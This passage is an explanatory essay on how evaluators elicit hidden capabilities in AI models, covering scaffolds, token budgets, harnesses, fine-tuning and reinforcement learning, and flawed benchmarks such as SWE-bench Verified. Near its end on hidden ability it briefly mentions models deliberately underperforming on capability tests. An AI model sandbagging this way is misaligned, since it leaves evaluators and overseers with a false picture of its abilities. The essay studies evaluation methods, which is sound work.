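Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues could measure had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time compute required was typically below 1% of the original training compute, although training on the cleaned scientific papers took about 10%. They estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost around $50 million, so 1% of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. These sums exclude researchers' salaries, but many organizations that could never train such a model could afford them.

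The weak point is the conversion into one unit, because a high number can mean that the enhancement works very well or that extra training does very little for that particular test, and the ratio doesn't show which. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 when people rated how well it followed instructions, and no gain on many standard language tests. The straight-line method gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one math benchmark for the cleaned papers combined with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high.

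The measured gain also depends on the test. Toolformer had access to a translation system but was no better at translation, so its gain there was 1. People who invent a technique tend to publish it with benchmarks on which it looks good, which biases the gains upward. Chain-of-thought prompting showed smaller gains when Davidson and colleagues calculated them from a newer family of models. For many agents, the gain can't be calculated at all. A model without tools can't run a chemistry robot however much its developer spends on training, so there is no C′ to put into the formula.

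The gains from different enhancements probably don't multiply. If three enhancements each have a gain of 10, using all of them on the same task is unlikely to give a gain of 1,000, since they often fix the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues suspected strongly diminishing returns but found few studies that reported results for enhancements both separately and in combination. Each figure is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude for one technique on one kind of test.

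### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published a more controlled comparison in March 2024. Its researchers tested how much a modest further effort could improve a model that its developer had already trained to be useful. They kept the tasks the same and changed the version of GPT-4 and the scaffold one step at a time.

The 195 tasks came in 12 groups. Some involved repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game or training an image classifier. In others, the agent had to answer difficult questions, which it could research on the web, or make rough numerical estimates without the internet. These question-answering tasks made up about 60% of the weight in the final score. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

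The simplest scaffold had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code. The most elaborate one added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and organizing the model's reasoning. The model also proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among them.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
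|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simplest, with a worked example in the prompt | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Simplest | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training thus added 25 points in these rounded figures (METR gives 26), about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. If the errors in the last two scores are independent, the margin of error on the gain is about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be zero or twice the measured figure.

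Two agents from outside METR did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent running the same model. One was a version of AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. The other used a standard software library and performed very poorly until METR changed how it handled commands that ran too long or printed too much. A tester who uses a well-known scaffold can therefore record less ability than a few lines of careful code would show.

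METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks at a difficulty where it expected to see differences, and it kept some groups of tasks only if an agent based on a later GPT-4 model solved at least one task in the group. Its researchers also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so a better prompt might have raised the 5%.

METR also gave reasons why the estimates might be too low. The tasks didn't focus on dangerous abilities, which may be further from what OpenAI had trained the model to do and so leave more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, without access to the weights, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Because most of the work went into the GPT-4 agents, the GPT-3.5 agents may have been weaker than they needed to be, which would exaggerate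 the gap between the two models and make METR's gains look small by comparison.

METR tentatively concluded that dramatically raising an agent's ability isn't easy once a developer has competently fine-tuned the model for this kind of work. This is consistent with the large gains that Davidson and colleagues reported. They mostly compared a technique with a plain baseline, on tests that suited the technique, whereas METR measured what was left to gain after OpenAI's work, across a mixture of tasks. The jump from 5% to 30% is also a different kind of gain from the rest, because OpenAI changed the weights and may have taught the model something new.

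### Larger token budgets

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they used up their 500,000 tokens. They tended to go in circles or repeat a mistake. This was the usual pattern for years, so evaluators could set a modest token limit without missing much capability.

The pattern changed with models released from about November 2025, at least for cyberattacks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, a hundred times METR's limit. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside AISI's, saw a similar effect when it allowed its agents 1,000 turns. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but less than newer ones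 did.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings, so if each adds 3 points, the total gain is about 13. Gaining another 13 points would require a budget of about a billion tokens. An evaluator who stops while the success rate is still rising this way has not measured its maximum.

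At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for the average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker would expect to pay $500 per success. Evaluations cost much more because they need many tasks and several repeats of each, so testers have a reason to economize that an attacker with one target doesn't have.

A fixed token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million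 tokens.

AISI summarizes results like these as a *time horizon*, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best recent models on cyber tasks, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. According to AISI, the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation. Progress also looked faster when AISI used the larger token budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

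Other kinds of task gain less. McFadyen and colleagues, who include AISI researchers, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded the largest that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
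| FrontierMath | Expert-level math | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer case of a test where more tokens don't help, since its usual budget is tiny and scores still hardly moved. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems, so one extra solution raises the score by more than 8 percentage points.

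These scores also partly reflect selection among several answers. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and credited it if any was correct. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, the grader picked out the correct answer, which a real user may be unable to do. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

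AISI's explanation for the differences is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds a contrast between offensive and defensive security tasks that fits this explanation. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded more often with a larger budget. On BOTS v1, where the agent investigates an attack by searching through logs, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement. The agent often used it for more searches after overlooking the decisive entry, and could not tell from the logs that it had gone wrong.

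### The same model on two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a recent example of how much a harness can add. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions. Players must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve all the games.

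ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compacts the record when a game runs long. ARC Prize ran Astra on both with six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

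| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, a difference of about 36 points. With reasoning switched off, the difference was more than 61 points. Both harnesses provide all the information needed to solve the games, so the adapter's advantage comes from what the model can keep and reuse. On the Standard harness, a model that works out a game's rules but records them badly has to work them out again.

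The adapter produced the better result and also cost less. At maximum effort, the full set of games cost $26,098 on the Standard harness and $17,332 with the adapter. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. More computation therefore doesn't explain the adapter's higher score.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. People can still disagree about whether the higher score reflects the model's own ability. In a separate demonstration with a third harness, Astra could also run code. It wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that searched for a route through a maze and predicted the movements of guards. The model can now write, during the test, part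 of what a human engineer used to put into a scaffold.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses gives a false picture of progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score is 62.7%. Astra's score on that harness is still about eight times Sol's, but the other 37 points of the advertised difference came from running Astra with the adapter and Sol without it.

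## Whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it

Unlike prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Enough training can teach a network almost anything, and a base model was itself trained from random weights. Passing a test after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a model already had the ability, unless the training supplied very little of it.

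Suppose a model answers every question in English, even questions asked in Basque. If fine-tuning on twenty short examples gets it to answer in good Basque, it must have learned the language earlier, because twenty examples are too few to teach Basque vocabulary and grammar. If it takes two million sentences, the fine-tuning probably taught it the language.

In many real cases, it is less clear whether fine-tuning brought out an ability or taught it. OpenAI's later training of GPT-3 greatly improved its step-by-step reasoning, and post-training of GPT-4 raised its score on METR's agent tasks by about 25 points, but neither result shows how much of the ability was already there. To find out, researchers look at how few examples the training needs and how few weights it has to change. They also check whether an untrained or weaker network gains as much from the same data, and whether the original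 model sometimes succeeded when given many attempts.

### How little data is enough

In 2023, LIMA turned a base model into a strong instruction-follower by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. The paper proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

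Two papers from 2025, LIMO and s1, used small sets of examples to fine-tune models for reasoning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, cite LIMO for the finding that a thousand examples are enough for this kind of fine-tuning. According to the Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, s1 mainly concerned a method for getting a model to benefit from extra computation.

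The essay supports the view that post-training mostly draws out what a base model already has, but it cautions readers about the conclusions they draw from LIMA. A few thousand examples can raise scores on a narrow set of chat benchmarks without helping much on harder tasks, which the essay gives as the reason Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. It also reports the main counterargument, that some developers got steady gains in math from as many as 14.3 million training examples. That looks more like teaching, although most of the gain came early in training.

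The number of examples is a crude test of whether fine-tuning taught an ability or brought it out, because examples differ in how much information they carry. A thousand yes-or-no labels contain at most 1,000 bits, while a thousand worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each contain 5 million tokens, about as much text as forty novels. If a stronger model wrote those solutions, a weaker model could learn a good deal from them.

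### Measuring what the model absorbs

A better measure would count only the information that the model didn't already have. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one for fine-tuning on examples with known answers. Just before the model trains on each example, they record the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. Encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, which is zero if the model is certain of the correct answer and 2 bits if it guesses evenly among four options.

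They add up these costs over all n training examples. They then subtract what the finished model would need for n new examples of the same kind:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The difference estimates how much useful information training added to the weights.

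In a hypothetical case, two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing and finish with the same score, so comparing their scores before and after training doesn't distinguish them.

| | Model that had the ability | Model that had to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer during training | 2 bits for five examples, then 0.1 | Falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.1 |
| Total cost of the 100 answers | 19.5 bits | 105 bits |
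| Finished model's cost for 100 new answers | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Excess description length | 9.5 bits | 95 bits |

One example can be enough when a model only needs to find out what the user wants. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct answers. A single example shows which kind of answer the user wants, and the model doesn't have to learn any arithmetic to give it.

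The most convincing evidence for the measure comes from an experiment that controlled what the model knew. Donoway and colleagues report in a preview of their results that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers, the measure fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same measure, also finds that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Its tests range from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning.

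However, the measure has no natural cutoff between bringing out an ability and teaching it. A model that has half of an ability and needs to learn the rest would fall in between. Learning the answer format can also look like learning the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They developed the theory for fine-tuning on known answers, so it doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

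### The shortest program that works

Few-example fine-tuning, small changes to the weights and prompting all seem to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, but their results are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by treating each as a computer program that has access to the model. The program's length includes its code and any compressed prompt, training data or new weights that it carries. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

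C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

If this length is small for a difficult task, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the length of any working program is only an upper limit.

In one study, three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K word problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

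The researchers also applied their methods to an Olmo3-7B network with random weights. It never solved more than 1.1% of the GSM8K problems, while the base model reached 67.6%, so the adaptation data alone couldn't have produced the ability.

But the best scores often needed much longer programs. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full copy of the model's weights. At that length, the measure gives no reason to believe the final gains came from latent ability. This partly supports critics of the hypothesis, such as Raghavendra and Lambert, who pointed out that performance keeps rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should always name a target score, since a model may need little information to become good at a task but a lot to become excellent.

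A short program can still be hard to find. The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it. A safe's combination is also short, but a thief who doesn't know it may need to try a million numbers. Whether a capability is reachable can depend more on the data and computation needed for the search than on the length of the resulting program.

### How few weights have to change

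*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a network's underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that altered which abilities the network used. Abilities that seemed to have disappeared came back after a few steps of further training, much faster than a network could have learned them from scratch.

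If a small wrapper is enough, changing a few of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, should be enough too. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), which Donoway also worked on, tested this by training only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of the billions in a typical model.

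Morris and colleagues went further with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and a program rewards correct answers. Their method adds fixed patterns of changes across the network and trains only the few numbers that control how strongly each pattern is applied. With 13 trained numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 91% of GSM8K problems. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, enough for about 26 letters of plain text and too little to store a course in arithmetic.

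The size of the gain is less certain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text, but as 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from another paper. The improvement on GSM8K was therefore either 15 points or less than 4. Results on harder tests are more informative. Across six math benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Training just the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

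Ordinary fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions gave only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details, such as phrasing, while a reward indicates only whether an attempt was right. If this hypothesis holds, a tester who fine-tunes on solutions may need to make far larger changes to the model than one who uses rewards to bring out the same ability.

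Small changes to a model can also be cheap. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to raise the reasoning performance of a model with 1.5 billion weights by more than 20%. Their best version solved 43.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Training and evaluating it cost about $9. That excludes the cost of making the original model, which someone who downloads the model doesn't pay.

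### Reinforcement learning and the crossing curves

Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning, because it produced today's reasoning models. In this training, the model attempts each problem several times without seeing a worked solution, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If a model makes eight attempts and all of them fail, every reward equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the training. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight about 99% of the time. This training can therefore strengthen something a model sometimes does, but it is harder to see how it could create something the model never does.

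Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or brings out existing ones. They compared models before and after training on math, programming and visual problems, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models usually caught up and then overtook them.

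A hypothetical test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 80% but lowers it on B to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Original model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the original model is the better choice when someone can make 100 attempts and recognize a correct one.

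Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. They tested the model on the same problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
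| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps helped almost equally on the training problems and on other problems. After that, the one-attempt score rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the others. Much of the later training probably taught the model about the training problems in particular. Over the same period, the model lost some of its ability to solve other problems when given many attempts.

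On AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own more typical answers, which suggests that it could have written them itself. They checked this on only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

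*Distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen math model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, did better than the original at every number of attempts they tested. They conclude that distillation can teach new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mainly makes existing ones more reliable.

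### Lucky guesses and other objections

Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the correct one. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts may have guessed the answer rather than reasoned its way to it.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The original model had valid solutions for five of the six remaining hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Programming problems showed the same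 crossing pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the result, although the AIME check covered few problems.

With enough attempts, the original models outperform the trained ones less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the original model solved 96.2% within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues trained it with six algorithms, and all six versions did slightly better, at 96.4% to 97.4%. The largest difference is only six problems and may be chance, and the original model did overtake the trained one on this test when training ran longer. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model missed four that the original had solved but solved one that the original had not. What the original model can solve seems to strongly influence what training achieves, but these figures don't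 establish it as a strict limit.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could go past that limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can, in a title that ends with the words "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum is a sequence of problems chosen to suit what the model can do at each stage. It could plausibly help by making the model solve hard problems often enough to learn from them. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, so it almost never earns a reward. Training on easier problems might raise its success rate to one in 100, and the model could then learn from the hard problem directly. Each stage would only strengthen something the model already did at times, yet the final model could reliably solve problems that the original would almost never solve.

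Whether to call the final ability new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer, so saying that the base model could already solve a problem means little without the number of attempts it needs. If each attempt costs one cent and a problem takes 1,000 attempts on average, a solution costs about $10, and it is reasonable to say the ability was within reach. If it takes a billion attempts, a solution costs about $10 million, and the training would have made a real difference to what people can do.

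Whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it also depends on whether the user can pick out the correct answer. A patient can't pick the correct diagnosis out of a thousand answers. For a patient, then, a fine-tuned model that usually gives the correct diagnosis on the first try has an ability that the original model could not provide, even if the original would have included that diagnosis among the thousand.

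### What the Qwen results may owe to Qwen

Several of these experiments rely on Qwen models, which may be unusual. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama at every update size they tried on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B scored 94.7% with 13 trained parameters. They note that this may fit reports that Qwen's main training included similar problems.

If a model has already seen many problems with their answers, a small amount of fine-tuning may bring back remembered answers instead of a general ability to reason. The fine-tuning would still bring out something already in the weights, but the model could fail on new problems of the same difficulty.

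One way to test whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it is to give rewards unrelated to correctness, for example by flipping a coin for each attempt. A model can't learn which answers are right from such rewards. If its score rises anyway, the training has probably pushed it toward a habit it already had, such as writing longer solutions, or toward answers it remembers. If another family of models gains nothing from the same random rewards, the first model's gain reflects its earlier training and shouldn't be generalized to reinforcement learning as a whole.

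Models with published training data make this easier to check. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose SmolLM3 and Olmo3 partly for this reason, and mostly tested versions from the end of the first stage of training. The published data also showed them that the post-trained versions had trained on GSM8K's practice problems. Those versions needed almost no adaptation to do well on GSM8K, but they may have learned part of that ability from the practice problems.

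### Whether less is hidden now than in GPT-4's time

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, then developers who use it on a large scale should leave fewer for others to discover. Some people who follow AI safety argue that this has happened, and that the amount of hidden ability has stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now spend heavily on training models to solve math and programming problems, which should bring out most of the easily reached ability at these tasks, at least within the amount of computation the model used during training.

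The argument has an explicit exception for messy tasks whose results are hard to check, such as running a small business or giving useful advice on laboratory work. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and these tasks can't be scored quickly. Supporters of the argument propose allowing for this by assuming that better elicitation could raise a model's performance on messy tasks to its level on well-trained ones. For example, if a model completes 80% of two-hour programming jobs and 30% of two-hour office jobs, a cautious assessor would treat it as able to complete 80% of both.

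The opposing view is that developers move on to the next model before anyone has studied the current one properly. People who work with a model for years find uses for it that its makers missed, as they did with GPT-3, and there is no obvious reason why this should have stopped. An assessor who assumes that little is hidden also assumes that today's testers are as good at elicitation as engineers will be over the next several years. Supporters of the first view answer that current models often fail because they reason badly, which no scaffold will fix, and they ask for examples of useful tasks that better elicitation would make possible.

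Yue and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning can leave much of a model's ability unelicited, even on math. On the problems outside the training set, the original Qwen model solved 10.2% with one attempt and 69.1% with 256. Their best training run raised the one-attempt score to 28.3%, closing less than a third of the gap. The remaining gap may be much smaller in a commercial model, because the 69.1% includes some lucky guesses and assumes a perfect judge to pick out the correct attempt, and because large developers train for much longer than a university group can.

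The evidence from newer models is mixed. METR's small, uncertain gain on GPT-4 fits the view that developers already do most of the elicitation. But newer models gained more than older ones from large token budgets in AISI's cyber tests, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 still depended heavily on the harness. So fine-tuning may now have less ability left to bring out, and more may depend on token budgets and harnesses.

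A direct test would be to have a skilled team apply every current technique to the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago and see how close those models come to today's. If they stayed far behind on both math and messy office work, they had little hidden ability. The test would still be incomplete if the models deliberately underperformed. In *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning worked better than prompting on models that did this.

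## What a failed test can rule out

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and runs a test that would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability, and the test would miss it in 120 of them. The other 700 would lack it and fail. So 120 of the 820 models that failed, or about 15%, would have the ability.

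This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If p is the chance the assessor gave beforehand and s is the test's *sensitivity*, the chance that it reveals an ability that is there, then

chance of the ability after a failure = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The table keeps p at 30% and varies the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance that the model has the ability after failing |
|---|---|
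| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A second failed test helps only if it could have detected a capability the first one missed. An independent test with 60% sensitivity would lower the 15% to about 6%. But if both tests run on the same harness, and the harness prevents the model from showing the capability, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

The sensitivity also depends on what counts as having the ability. A test that uses only prompts may reveal most abilities that a prompt can bring out, but hardly any that need a new scaffold. An evaluator therefore has to specify who would be trying to bring out the ability before estimating s. The two main ways to estimate it are to study why the model failed and to test a model in which someone has hidden a known ability.

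### Sorting the failures

METR's own work on GPT-4 produced only a small and uncertain gain. It has drafted guidelines for the first approach, which are meant to help evaluators measure what someone could get from a model with moderate further work, without doing all of that work themselves.

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. The model needs fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, access to a command line, room to reason in writing, and some way to manage tasks that exceed its memory. Larch's harness in the invented example would have failed this step because it gave the model no way to keep notes. The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three kinds.

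| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the task's instructions | Repairs it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leaves it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repairs it, or tries a general fix on the practice tasks and accepts the failures that remain |

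A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples include refusing a request on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning usually corrects, and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget left. METR suggests some signs of such a bad habit: an attentive person can spot it without expert knowledge, and the errors recur in the same direction. Training could correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but one that guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others is probably bad at judging difficulty.

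When there is a tradeoff, a change that improves performance on one task may worsen it on another. If the evaluator tells the careful model to hurry, for example, the model may finish more long tasks but make more mistakes on short ones.

These choices can decide whether a model passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and Larch completes 30 of its 100 jobs on a better harness. Of the 70 failures, 10 are spurious, 25 are tradeoffs and 35 are real. If the evaluator counts only the spurious failures as successes, Larch scores 40 and stays below the threshold. Counting the tradeoffs too raises its score to 65, which passes.

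METR wants outside reviewers to read the transcripts of failed runs, since an evaluator who hopes for a low score has a reason to call failures real. It also lists a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning sign of poor elicitation, because a model should succeed at nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest. Another warning sign is erratic scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which suggest that the task is ambiguous or that something keeps crashing.

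At the end, the evaluators state that they don't know of any easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR would ideally have another team check this later by trying to beat the score. Such attempts could also be used to estimate the first team's sensitivity, meaning how often it finds an ability that a model has. If a second team, working independently, brings out an ability in ten models, and the first team had found it in six of them, the first team's sensitivity is about 60%. The true figure is lower if both teams tend to overlook the same things, which is likely when they have read the same papers.

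METR calls its recommendations informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure behave as described.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Some spurious failures come from the test itself. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, contains 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source software. The model is given the report and the code, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden automatic tests.

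OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults had survived. At least six experienced engineers had examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

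| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the problem never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The bug report doesn't include that name, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The model is told about only one of them, but the tests check all three.

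Repeating the test doesn't help with a fault like this. If a model fixed the first bug correctly 64 times but gave the function a name other than the one the test required, it would be scored as failing 64 times. Even with good elicitation, the test's sensitivity on that problem is close to zero.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, where one would expect to find most of the broken ones. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of those were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and this may have been because models were reaching the limit of the test. Someone looking at those scores could easily have concluded instead that models were reaching the limit of their ability.

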